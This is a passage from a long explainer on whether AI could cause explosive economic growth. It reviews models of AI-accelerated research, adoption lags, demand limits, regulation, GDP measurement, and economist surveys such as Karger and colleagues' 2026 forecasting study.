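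The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they list has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using it and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7% a point, below their 9%. The calculation is a reason to doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, but it can't show that one is far away.

Basil Halperin co-wrote both this paper and the one with the six-year singularity. The results are compatible because this paper describes AI that helps researchers today, while the other starts with AI that has replaced them in software.

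A self-sustaining loop could also stop, because AI may be very good at improving some algorithms and useless for improving others. If two processes each use half the computing power and AI nearly eliminates the computing power one of them needs, overall efficiency only about doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary bursts of progress "growth spurts". The first few years of rapid progress would look the same whether or not it was going to last.

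### More researchers or more capable ones?

The idea production function treats many weak researchers as equivalent to one brilliant one. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year students could do the work of a leading AI scientist. He therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power).

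If the amount of computing power is fixed, an explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone aren't enough, because the tasks that people still have to do limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of research, but the same computing power has to cover all of them, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

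He calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability. For efficiency, each doubling of research effort produces 1.07 doublings, barely above the one doubling that an explosion requires. For capability, he calculates how much research people and AI could do if computing power were unlimited and the only constraint were the tasks that still need humans. Each doubling of research effort produces 3.45 doublings of that maximum.

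He then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose to reflect the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because its return was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Estimates of that rate in his sources range from about 9% to more than 200% a year.

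Capability may be a bigger obstacle than these results suggest. Tadepalli gets the share of automated tasks from METR's time horizons, using the lengths of 96 METR tasks. METR assembled those tasks to test AI agents, so their lengths may not match those of the tasks researchers spend their time on. His main estimate is that AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human tasks every time its horizon doubles. Data from Mertens and colleagues on ordinary text-based work suggest that halving the failure rate takes ten or more doublings. If research tasks behaved like that, the return on capability would fall from 3.45 to about 0.3, and no improvement in efficiency could start an explosion. The comparison is loose, but the ranges in his simulations exclude automation that slow.

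The elasticity between tasks matters less here. Tadepalli uses 0.61, the same as *GATE*. With Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, the return on capability would be about 1.9, still well above one.

The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, the bottleneck that worried Whitfill and Wu. It omits some possible sources of faster progress too. If AI became far better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count that only as greater efficiency. It also can't describe full automation, because it assumes people always keep some research tasks.

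### An explosion in AI without an explosion in GDP

Some of these models include the wider economy. Higher output funds further progress in the models of Erdil and Besiroglu and of Davidson and colleagues. It also does so in the three-loop condition from Cunningham and colleagues, where output can mean either GDP or one company's revenue. Whitfill and Wu, Tadepalli, and the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues study AI progress with computing power held fixed. An "explosion" in these three means that AI or its algorithms improve faster and faster, and the calculations don't include GDP.

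AI progress could accelerate without making economic growth accelerate too. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities would probably include coding, mathematics and other work where a computer can quickly check the answer. An AI system could keep getting better at cutting the cost of training its successor without getting better at running a building site, because training on the first task provides little of the data needed for the second.

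In that case, the loop between AI and algorithms would keep accelerating, but each improvement in algorithms would do less and less for the rest of the economy. However, an AI system built to optimize algorithms could find a way for AI to learn new jobs from a few examples, and progress would then quickly spread to other kinds of work. Nobody knows how likely this is.

The economic loop may also start inside AI companies long before it shows up in national statistics. A company whose models improve can earn more, buy more chips and train better models, even if GDP hardly changes. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening, although much of the spending still depends on investors' expectations. For the loop to run through the whole economy, better AI has to raise GDP, and they found little direct evidence of how much it does.

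## What stands between capable AI and higher measured output?

Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but they don't expect GDP to keep pace with it. They expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", Milton Friedman's phrase about monetary policy. In their baseline, advanced economies grow 4 to 5% a year over the next 10 to 15 years, about twice the current rate, and they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely. They make no claim about growth in 2080 or 2100.

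In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
- Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

A long list of requirements can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each of the five had a 70% chance and they were independent, there would be only a 17% chance that all five held. But AI that could do most jobs would probably be good at research too, so the requirements are likely to hold or fail together. In GATE, growth reaches 30% a year without any automated research, so fast growth may not need all five.

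### How quickly firms adopt AI

Businesses have usually taken decades to make full use of a new technology. *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction*, from the US think tank AEI, dates the start of electrification to the 1890s. Electricity overtook steam power around 1920 and finished replacing it by the 1940s. Brad DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, explains that factories needed new layouts, skills and business models before they benefited from electric power. Computers were also slow to raise productivity. Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains came only in the late 1990s.

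Such delays greatly reduce growth. With GATE's elasticity, automating 30% of tasks within three years gives growth of 22% a year, but automating the same tasks over 50 years, as long as electricity took, gives only 1.2%.

A European Investment Bank study cited in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo* found that adopting AI raises labor productivity, especially in medium-sized and large firms. Part of the gain came with extra capital investment. The *Delo* article, *Uspeh umetne inteligence še ni uspeh gospodarstva*, adds that firms also need good data, trained staff and new ways of working.

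Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics told Yascha Mounk, in *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, that official statistics so far show no big drop in the number of translators, customer service agents or programmers, the three groups where he would expect AI to have the largest effects. He still thinks AI will probably matter as much as the Industrial Revolution.

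Trammell gave another reason for delay in an interview with Epoch AI. Automating one task may save no time if a person still has to do a related one. Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, who co-wrote the study behind Acemoglu's task ratings, once explained a point to Trammell by email and then discussed it with him in a video call. An AI system might have written the email faster, but she would then have had to learn its wording before the call, so it was quicker to write the email herself. A task-based model would predict a gain from automating the email, but there is none until AI can also take the call. Trammell concludes that growth from AI may come later than these models predict, and then more suddenly. It could also be larger, because a single AI system with a huge memory could combine far more tasks than one person can.

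AI may spread faster than electricity did, because firms can use it through computers they already own and it could help them reorganize. If AI could do a whole job, adopting it might not be much harder than hiring someone. Moll and Imas argue that AI is different from a million new workers. That seems right for systems that can do only part of a job, such as writing emails but not taking calls, but it is less clear for systems that can do the whole job.

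### What people will want to buy

If firms do automate quickly, growth depends on what people buy with their higher incomes. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) points out that almost all economic studies of AI cover how much more people could produce, and few cover what the extra output would be for.

Moll and Imas expect people to keep spending on messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods". In *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that part of the value of relational goods and services comes from a human's involvement, so they stay scarce when machines are plentiful. Patel questioned whether such services could be a big part of an economy in which machines build the factories and do the research.

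Ian Goldin, an Oxford economist, makes a simpler calculation in The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026). He expects AI to have little effect on productivity in care, construction and hospitality. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the US and UK economies, so doubling productivity there would raise total output by only 20%. The gain would be smaller if one sector's output can't easily replace another's, about 11% with an elasticity of substitution of one half and nobody changing jobs. But Goldin treats the list of affected sectors as fixed, and capable robots would make it much longer.

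The growth economist Dietrich Vollrath raised a broader objection in his review of Davidson's 2021 report. If productivity rises by 30% a year and a third of that reaches workers as higher pay, wages double about every seven years. Somebody who starts work at 21 would then earn roughly four times as much by 35, and might retire or cut back to 15 hours a week. If enough people work less and invest less, productivity can rise this fast while output hardly changes.

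People also change what they buy as they get richer. When refrigerators get cheap, they spend the savings on a vacation, surgery or a class rather than a dozen refrigerators. Suppose people at first divide their spending equally between goods whose productivity grows by 50% a year and services whose productivity grows by 10%. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is one half, average productivity growth falls from 30% to about 17% after ten years and 12% after twenty. Vollrath also doubts that people want innovation everywhere. He wouldn't want a restaurant meal with his wife to be more efficient, and he expects some services to sell because they are slow and done by hand.

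He therefore put the chance of explosive growth in world output at about zero, even if AI could replace people at every task. He guessed that explosive growth in productivity had a 20% chance.

Davidson replied that the average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American average. Output could therefore rise sixfold before everyone had as much as Americans do now, which would take about seven years at 30% growth a year. Vollrath accepted this as a good counterargument. He also agreed that people may always want better health, so they might keep building AI systems for medical research even after they had enough robot butlers.

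Leisure can't offset such growth for long either. To cancel productivity growth of 30% a year, people would have to reduce the labor and capital they use by 23% every year. A 40-hour week would shrink to less than three hours within a decade. Shorter hours also reduce output less once AI does most of the work. In the textbook production function, halving hours lowers output by 38%, but if labor's exponent fell from 0.7 to 0.1, it would lower output by only 7%.

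Vollrath thinks limits on demand will eventually slow growth, perhaps only when productivity is 100 or 1,000 times today's level. He suggested this could take decades or centuries, though growth of 30% a year would multiply output a hundredfold in 18 years. For the world as a whole, his objection is a better reason to think a growth explosion would end than to think it can't start. The objection applies sooner in rich countries, which are the ones Moll and Imas discuss.

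### Buyers, investors and attackers

Many people worry that AI could cause a slump by taking away the wages that workers spend as customers. Imas notes in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that every forecast in Cunningham's collection is positive, and that he found no discussion of a collapse in demand in the papers behind them.

In theory, output can fall when machines become more productive. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (2024) describes a model in which a firm replaces its workers once machines are productive enough. The firm's profit rises, but its output drops substantially. If the machines keep improving, output recovers and passes its original level. The paper calls the model too simple to describe a real economy quantitatively.

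In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, and GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI. If labor's share would otherwise have stayed at 60%, workers as a group earn about 1% less than without AI, while owners of capital earn about 80% more. The owners would have to buy all of the extra output, either to consume or to invest. Spending on new data centers counts toward GDP just as consumer spending does, so investment can replace consumer spending for as long as investors expect a return.

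Trammell told Epoch AI that in some growth models, companies innovate only if they can expect a temporary monopoly on the result. If competitors overtake each new product too quickly, nobody earns enough to pay for the next one. He thinks language models may be an example, because companies spend heavily on a better model and customers soon switch to a rival's. Goldin says companies are spending $2.4 trillion in the current boom, which he expects to end in a market crash.

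If an economy would otherwise grow by 15% a year, cyberattacks would have to be destroying about a fifth of its output by the fifth year to bring average growth over the period below 10%. A loss that stays the same share of output every year lowers the level of GDP, but not its growth rate. *Who Pays?*, from the US think tank CSIS, argues that the heaviest losses may fall on small and foreign firms because they have fewer resources for security. An attack on something essential, such as the financial system that Jones worries about, would do far more damage than attacks spread over many small firms. Fear of attacks could also slow AI adoption before any serious attack happened.

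Besiroglu argues in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* that, with automated research, growth can accelerate even if the pessimistic estimate of returns to research for the whole US economy is right. But his argument assumes that AI can replace workers throughout the economy, so it depends on how quickly firms automate.

More research may also add less to output than it earns for the companies that pay for it. Trammell mentions work by James Bessen and a co-author finding that companies' R&D increasingly takes business from earlier innovations. An online store can make its founder a billionaire by winning customers who would otherwise have bought nearly the same things at Walmart for a penny more. AI could speed up this kind of research enormously with little effect on GDP. Trammell isn't sure that Bessen's explanation is entirely right.

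### Regulation and liability

Garicano points out that even if AI invented many cancer drugs, they would still have to go through years of clinical trials and regulatory approval. If a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test, instant discovery would cut the total only from ten years to seven.

A fixed delay for trials doesn't necessarily limit how many drugs arrive afterwards. If AI finds ten times as many useful drugs and hospitals can test them all at once, ten times as many reach patients each year once the trials end. The number of patients and doctors available for trials may therefore limit growth more than the waiting time does. But a seven-year wait takes up most of a ten-year forecast.

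A bank or hospital that hands work to AI usually remains liable for mistakes, so it has a good reason to pay someone to check the results. If checking takes a fifth of the time that the work used to take, employees can become at most five times as productive, no matter how fast the AI is. This limit would last until courts and insurers accepted unchecked work. Countries that accepted it earlier would gain an advantage, and Erdil and Besiroglu expect such pressure to weaken restrictions over the century.

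### Energy, land and robots

Physical production might grow much faster than it does now if it needed no human labor. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of online posts, estimates the maximum rate from US input-output tables, which record what each industry needs from every other, such as the steel and electricity that go into a truck. It estimates that an economy's machines and buildings could produce a second set of themselves in about a year. This assumes full automation, no other technological progress and an economy concentrated on the industries that matter most for reproducing it.

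In the discussion below one post, a reader says many people expect chip production to hold back such growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* replies that chips are a fairly small part of the physical capital needed, and that the economy could make up for long production times by building more factories. But this reply concerns an economy already organized for rapid growth. Today's economy has to reorganize first, and in the meantime a shortage of chips or transformers could slow everything down.

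Land is a different kind of constraint because factories can't make more of it. Energy supply can grow, but new power plants take time to build. Goldin expects demand from data centers to raise energy costs, which would keep inflation and interest rates higher than otherwise. Higher rates would make chips, factories and robots more expensive to finance.

The one-year estimate also assumes that robots can already do the physical work. Even after someone designs robots that can, manufacturers have to build enough of them. If they start with a million and double the number every year, they need ten years to reach a billion. This delay is one of the better reasons to expect slower growth in the 2030s than forecasters of explosive growth predict, even if they are right about the technology.

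### What GDP misses

AI could also make people much better off without GDP showing it. To get real GDP, statisticians adjust total spending for changes in prices. Suppose a woman stops paying an accountant $500 for her tax return, uses a free AI system instead and spends the $500 on something else. Her spending stays the same. If the price index recorded that tax help had become free, real GDP would rise, but if tax help drops out of the index, the gain won't be counted in real GDP. New products cause a similar problem because they have no earlier price to compare with.

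Noahpinion's *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* disputes the economist Paul Krugman's view that AI has brought ordinary Americans hardly any benefits. It cites studies that found large gains to households from online shopping and good internet access. Such studies can estimate gains that GDP leaves out, but they depend on assumptions about what people would have been willing to pay.

Trammell makes a more fundamental objection that would apply even if statisticians measured every price perfectly. GDP growth is an average of the growth in different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. He thinks a good's share of spending often rises and then falls. A new product is expensive, so few people buy it. As it gets cheaper, people buy so much more that spending on it rises. Eventually they have nearly as much as they want, as with food in rich countries, and further price cuts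 reduce its share.

The goods whose production grows fastest might therefore always have a small weight. The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

| Goods | Share of spending | Yearly growth in quantity | Contribution to GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and almost free | 1% | 100% | 1.0 point |
| In between | 98% | 3% | 2.9 points |
| New and still expensive | 1% | 100% | 1.0 point |

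GDP grows by 4.9% in this case, although the output of some goods doubles every year. If new goods keep moving along the hump, growth could stay modest even after AI has automated everything. Trammell doubts this will happen, but he doesn't consider it crazy.

GDP can also exaggerate progress. In an economy that produced only horses, doubling the number of horses would double GDP. Yet Trammell points out that a person with unlimited horses would still be worse off than a middle-class American today. For either reason, a wager on official GDP, such as *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), can't show how much AI has improved people's lives.

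### Testing forecasts for the 2030s with today's data

Current productivity figures are a poor guide to the 2030s, partly because adopting AI can lower productivity at first. If 5 of a firm's 100 employees spend a year reorganizing its work around AI while the other 95 carry on as before, output per employee falls by 5%, even though the firm may be preparing for a large gain. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. As Delo notes, a slow start therefore proves neither that a technology has failed nor that a big jump is coming.

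Building data centers adds to demand and output immediately, before anyone has used them to produce more. Strong GDP growth during a construction boom is therefore weak evidence that AI has made other businesses more productive.

Early output figures would also look similar whether or not growth was about to take off. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth this year and its contribution doubles every year. After three years, output is about 0.7% higher than it would have been without AI, compared with 0.3% if the contribution stays at 0.1 points. Ordinary booms and recessions could easily hide that difference. But by the eighth year, the doubling contribution reaches almost 13 points.

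Data from the next few years can still count against models that predict fast growth soon. On its default settings, GATE projects that world output will grow by 23% in 2027, and ordinary GDP statistics can check that. For slower forecasts, comparing firms may be more useful than comparing national totals. If firms that reorganized around AI in the mid-2020s were still no more productive than their competitors in 2030, the J-curve would no longer be a convincing explanation.

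## Are the two groups answering the same question?

Someone who forecasts growth of 3% a year until 2035 doesn't necessarily disagree with someone who says growth would reach 30% if AI could do every job. The first person may simply doubt that such AI will exist by 2035. To find out whether they disagree, we would have to ask them both three questions:

- How fast will the economy be growing by a given date?
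- How fast would it grow if AI could do nearly all tasks?
- How likely is such AI by that date?

A forecast of what would happen if AI could do nearly all tasks is conditional. A forecast of what will actually happen is unconditional, and it combines the answers to the other two questions:

expected growth = chance of such AI × growth with it + chance of no such AI × growth without it

Three invented forecasters show how easily people can misread each other.

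| Forecaster | Chance of such AI by 2035 | Growth with it | Growth without it | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5% | 20% | 2% | 2.9% |
| Ben | 50% | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| Chloe | 50% | 3.8% | 2% | 2.9% |

Anna and Ben agree completely about economics, but Ben's forecast is almost four times as high because he expects AI to improve faster. Anna and Chloe publish the same forecast, although Chloe thinks powerful AI is ten times as likely as Anna does.

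Many forecasters publish a median instead of an average, which hides even more. Anna's median is 2% because she sees a 95% chance of ordinary growth. It would still be 2% if she put the chance of powerful AI at 40%, or if she expected powerful AI to bring 200% growth.

### Besiroglu's and Clancy's odds

Tamay Besiroglu answered two of these questions separately in *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a debate with the economist Matt Clancy. He thought there was about an 80% chance that AI as general and capable as people would arrive this century, and a 65% chance that explosive growth would follow. Multiplying the two gives a 52% chance of both.

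Clancy gave a 10 to 20% chance of explosive growth if such AI arrived, and thought the growth would most likely be near the low end of what counts as explosive. He gave no figure for how likely the AI was to arrive. If he used Besiroglu's 80% for that, his overall chance of explosive growth would be 8 to 16%. Even if he were certain that the AI would arrive, his overall chance would be no more than 20%, so he and Besiroglu mainly disagree about what such AI would do to the economy.

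Under their definition, growth had to be at least ten times the past century's average for at least a decade. Davidson's fourfold rise in GDP from unlimited cognitive labor would be over too soon to count.

Besiroglu ended the debate less confident than he began, and suggested that any conditional chance between 25% and 75% was reasonable. Multiplying that range by his 80% chance that the AI is developed gives an overall chance of 20% to 60%. The bottom of his conditional range is close to the top of Clancy's.

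A 52% chance this century is also compatible with a very small chance by 2035. If the 80% were spread evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, the chance of such AI by 2035 would be about 12%, and the chance of such AI followed by explosive growth would be about 8%. Besiroglu expected most automation to happen around the middle of the century, which would make the chance by 2035 even lower.

### What "substantial" growth means to economists

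The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls prominent economists. In late 2025 it asked its US and European panels whether adopting AI would substantially raise the growth of real income per person in the US and Western Europe over the next ten years. According to the center's summary, *AI and Growth* (2025), when answers were weighted by confidence, 46% of the US panel agreed or strongly agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed. The European panel's answers were almost the same.

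The center didn't say how much growth counts as substantial. Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute agreed with the statement and gave a better than even chance that AI would add at least 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth. That is about seven times Acemoglu's estimate, but someone who expects growth of 30% a year would also have agreed with the statement.

An "uncertain" vote is just as hard to interpret. In an earlier Kent Clark Center poll, Eric Maskin of Harvard thought AI would probably raise growth very substantially in the end, but he voted "uncertain" because he wasn't sure it would do so within ten years. In the center's 2025 poll, James Stock, also of Harvard, commented that his answer referred to national income, which includes company profits, and that he was less confident about personal income.

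The Kent Clark Center has also changed its questions. It earlier asked economists whether they agreed that using AI over the next ten years would raise growth in the two decades after that. An economist who expects AI to take a long time to raise growth could agree with that statement and disagree with the one from 2025 without changing their mind.

### A survey that asked the questions separately

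Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) avoided most of these problems in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by asking for numbers. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The survey took eight hours on average to complete. The research team includes Basil Halperin and Philip Trammell, who have both published models with explosive growth.

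Respondents first estimated how likely each of three levels of AI capability was by the end of 2030.

- **Slow progress:** AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days. Robots do the dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
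- **Rapid progress:** AI outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive. It shortens years of research to months or days. Robots can work in any home, and do the most dexterous jobs in advanced factories.

They then forecast US GDP growth, both unconditionally and under each of the three scenarios. The table gives each group's average probabilities and median growth forecasts.

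| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Growth 2025–29 | 2025–29 if rapid | Growth 2045–49 | 2045–49 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

We can learn little from the unconditional forecasts about what respondents think powerful AI would do. They are medians, and every group considers rapid progress unlikely, so the forecasts would be close to 2.5% almost regardless of what respondents expected in the rapid scenario.

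The conditional forecasts are much more informative. When the economists assume rapid AI progress, their growth forecast for 2045–49 rises by only one percentage point, to 3.5% a year, which is still below the 4.1% that the US averaged between 1951 and 1973. Karger and colleagues calculate that real GDP in 2050 would be 25% higher in the rapid scenario than in the economists' unconditional forecast.

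A minority of respondents agree with takeoff modelers, which the medians don't show. If progress is rapid, a quarter of the AI experts expect growth of at least 10% in 2045–49, while a quarter of the economists expect at least 4.5%.

The sample may not represent either profession well. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only about 3% completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited. Correcting for this lowered their growth forecast for 2045–49 under the rapid scenario from 4.0% to 3.5%.

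A second panel gave similar growth forecasts, even though it thought rapid AI progress was more likely. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the main survey, put the same questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. The unconditional growth forecast for 2025–29 was 2.5% in both, and the second panel's rapid-scenario forecast for 2045–49 was 4.0%.

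### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham concluded from his collection of published forecasts that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about economics. Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 and reached the opposite conclusion.

About 84% of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16.1% comes from economists expecting different growth in the same scenario, and only 0.3% comes from them assigning different probabilities to the scenarios. Disagreement about AI's economic effects therefore accounts for more than 50 times as much of the variance as disagreement about AI itself.

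But the second number is small partly because the economists expect growth to be only about a point higher in the rapid-progress scenario than in the others. The middle half of them give that scenario a chance of between 6.7% and 20%, and going from the low end of that range to the high end changes expected growth by about 0.13 points. If they all expected 30% growth in the rapid scenario, the same difference in probability would change it by 3.7 points.

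The two studies also compare different forecasts. Karger and colleagues compare economists' forecasts with one another, while Cunningham's collection includes both Acemoglu's forecast, which assumes AI affects less than 5% of the economy, and GATE, a model in which AI eventually does everything. Cunningham can be right that published forecasts assume very different AI even if most economists would forecast modest growth for any AI he described to them.

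The survey gives some support for that. Economists who thought rapid AI progress was relatively likely didn't expect more growth from it than the more skeptical ones did. In the rapid scenario, they forecast growth of 3.3% for 2025–29, while the more skeptical economists forecast 3.5%.

### Is rapid progress the same as full automation?

A takeoff modeler could object that the rapid scenario is weaker than full automation. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenario describes what AI can do, not what firms use it for, and that regulation, social norms or slow integration could delay its use. Respondents also predicted which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best match in 2030. The panel might choose the rapid scenario even if AI fell somewhat short of the description.

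The cost of AI also matters. In the survey, AI counts as having a capability once it can do the work reliably for no more than a human professional's salary. Suppose a firm pays $60,000 a year for an AI worker, hardware wears out at 30% a year and investors want a 10% return. That payment would cover hardware worth $150,000, ten times the cost in Erdil and Besiroglu's main calculation. At that price, their formula gives growth of about 6% a year instead of 30%. So even on a takeoff modeler's assumptions, AI that just met the survey's standard might not produce explosive growth at first.

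The forecasts for 2025–29 are a particularly poor test. The scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, so that AI need not exist during those five years. The 3.3% forecast mostly reflects how fast respondents think the economy would grow while AI was improving.

The forecasts for 2045–49 don't have this problem, because firms would have had at least 14 years to adopt the technology. AI workers should also be much cheaper by then. If the price of computing keeps halving every two and a half years, the $150,000 of hardware would cost less than $2,500 after 15 years. The economists still forecast growth of only 3.5%.

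Their other answers suggest they weren't imagining full automation in practice. In the rapid scenario, they expect generative AI to assist with 62% of working hours by 2050, so they do expect wide adoption. But they also expect 55% of adults to still be working or looking for work, compared with 62% now. Takeoff models get explosive growth from AI that replaces workers in enormous numbers, whereas these economists seem to expect AI that mostly works alongside people.

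The survey also has a gap between 2030 and 2044. If output grew by 15% a year in the 2030s and then slowed to 3.5%, the answers about 2045–49 would miss the boom. The economists probably don't expect such a boom either. In the rapid scenario, they forecast that median household income will rise from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050, after inflation, which is 0.8% a year. A boom could fit that forecast only if almost all the gains went to the rich.

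Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey displayed historical data prominently next to each question. This could explain part of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain why the economists' forecasts are about 26 points below GATE's, especially since a quarter of the AI experts saw the same charts and still forecast 10% or more.

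### How Anthropic's scenarios depend on their conditions

The scenarios that Korinek and colleagues wrote for Anthropic show how much a forecast can depend on its assumptions. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) describes the two larger ones. In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly on its own, and the economy grows at twice its normal rate. In the extreme scenario, AI beats people at nearly every knowledge task, does almost all of that work autonomously and creates practically no new jobs. Growth then reaches 15% a year, which NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) puts at more than seven times the current pace.

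All three scenarios use the same model, but the GDP gain by 2030 is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, mostly because Korinek and colleagues assume different AI and adoption in each. Anthropic also lets readers enter their own beliefs about AI and see what the economy would look like.

Changing the economics matters less in this model. One important assumption is how easily the economy can add capital, such as computers and data centers. The State of AI reports that if capital expands half as easily, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21.3% higher than without AI, instead of 32%, and the average wage is 9.2% lower than without AI. That is a big change, especially for workers, but much smaller than a factor of 20.

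This is weaker support than it seems for Cunningham's view that AI progress matters most, because the scenarios combine what AI can do with how much firms use it. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all tasks, and firms use it in 60% of those cases. If they used the same AI in 8% of them, it would do 4% of the economy's work, as in the modest scenario, and the simple formula's estimate of the productivity gain would fall from 14.4% to about 1.9%. Someone could therefore accept everything the extreme scenario assumes about AI's abilities and still expect a small effect by 2030. Korinek made the same point when he told NPR that amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

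Anthropic's extreme scenario and Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario look similar, but their growth figures are 15% and 3.3% a year. Part of the difference is in what the figures measure, because the 15% is the rate reached in 2030, while the 3.3% from the survey is a five-year average. In the extreme scenario, a 32% GDP gain spread over five years, on top of normal growth of 2% a year, averages a little under 8% a year. The survey's five years also end before 2030, when growth in the extreme scenario is fastest.

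Differences in the AI's assumed abilities can't explain the rest of the difference in growth estimates. The survey's rapid scenario assumes more capable AI in one respect, because it includes robots that do physical work, while Anthropic's scenario covers knowledge work. But Anthropic's economists assume that firms put the AI to use, whereas the survey let respondents judge how quickly that would happen.

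### How much of the gap remains?

Some forecasts are much closer together when they cover the same period. Erdil led the work on GATE but doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Besiroglu's odds of explosive growth this century, if spread evenly, imply only a small chance of it by 2035. Both may be closer to cautious economists about the next decade than GATE's results suggest. Amodei's figure of 10 to 15% and Aschenbrenner's of 30% stay high because both expect AI to become powerful enough for such growth within a few years.

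Asking both groups to assume the same AI progress closes little of the gap. The economists' unconditional growth forecast for 2045–49 is 27.5 percentage points below GATE's 30%. Assuming rapid progress closes one of those points, and using the AI experts' forecast instead closes about three. Some of the remaining gap arises because the economists forecast US growth, while GATE forecasts world growth. Some also arises because the economists were asked about AI that can do a job, while GATE models AI that has replaced the people doing it. A survey that asked respondents to assume complete replacement of workers, at a stated price, would show how much of the gap comes from this second difference.

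Clancy and Besiroglu came closest to such a test, because they agreed on the AI, the growth rate and how long that growth had to last. Besiroglu still put the probability of explosive growth at 65%, while Clancy gave a range centered on 15%.

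## How much do different starting beliefs explain?

In their 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu agreed that economic growth has sped up enormously in the past. Besiroglu argued that this history rules out starting with a very low probability of explosive growth, but Clancy still considered explosive growth much less likely than Besiroglu did. A prior is the belief someone holds before looking at a piece of evidence. Priors about growth come largely from two historical records, which support opposite conclusions.

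### 150 years of steady growth

As Jones describes, US income per person has grown by a steady 2% a year for 150 years, through electricity, the combustion engine and computers, making Americans almost 20 times as rich. If AI is another technology of this kind, 2% is the obvious forecast. Official forecasters seem to agree. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?*, the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both expect US GDP to grow by less than 2% a year over the next decade.

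The Bennett School of Public Policy also judges AI forecasts against past growth. It credits broadband with adding about one percentage point to annual US growth in the late 1990s, and compares the 15% growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario with China's rise over the past quarter century. Even that comparison is generous to the scenario, because China never sustained growth above 10%, according to Davidson, and it grew partly by adopting technology that richer countries already had.

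Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, gives a rough idea of how much we can infer from 150 years of steady growth. It puts the chance of a lasting break at about 6% in the next ten years and about a third in the next 75, so the record is much stronger evidence against a break by 2035 than against one by 2100. The chance of a tenfold increase must be lower than these figures, because a break could also be a slowdown.

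Growth may also have stayed at 2% only because the effort behind it kept increasing. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that growth held steady because a growing number of researchers made up for ideas getting harder to find. Automation may also have helped keep growth steady, since Jones and Tonetti estimate that most productivity growth since 1950 depended on machines taking over new tasks.

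On this view, growth could move away from 2% in either direction. The United Nations expects population growth to slow, which would probably mean fewer new researchers and slower growth, but AI researchers could speed growth up. Davidson also finds that models rarely produce steady growth forever unless one of their numbers has exactly the right value. In the formula for new ideas, for example, a constant number of researchers produces steady growth only if P is exactly one. Growth fades if P is slightly lower and explodes if it is slightly higher.

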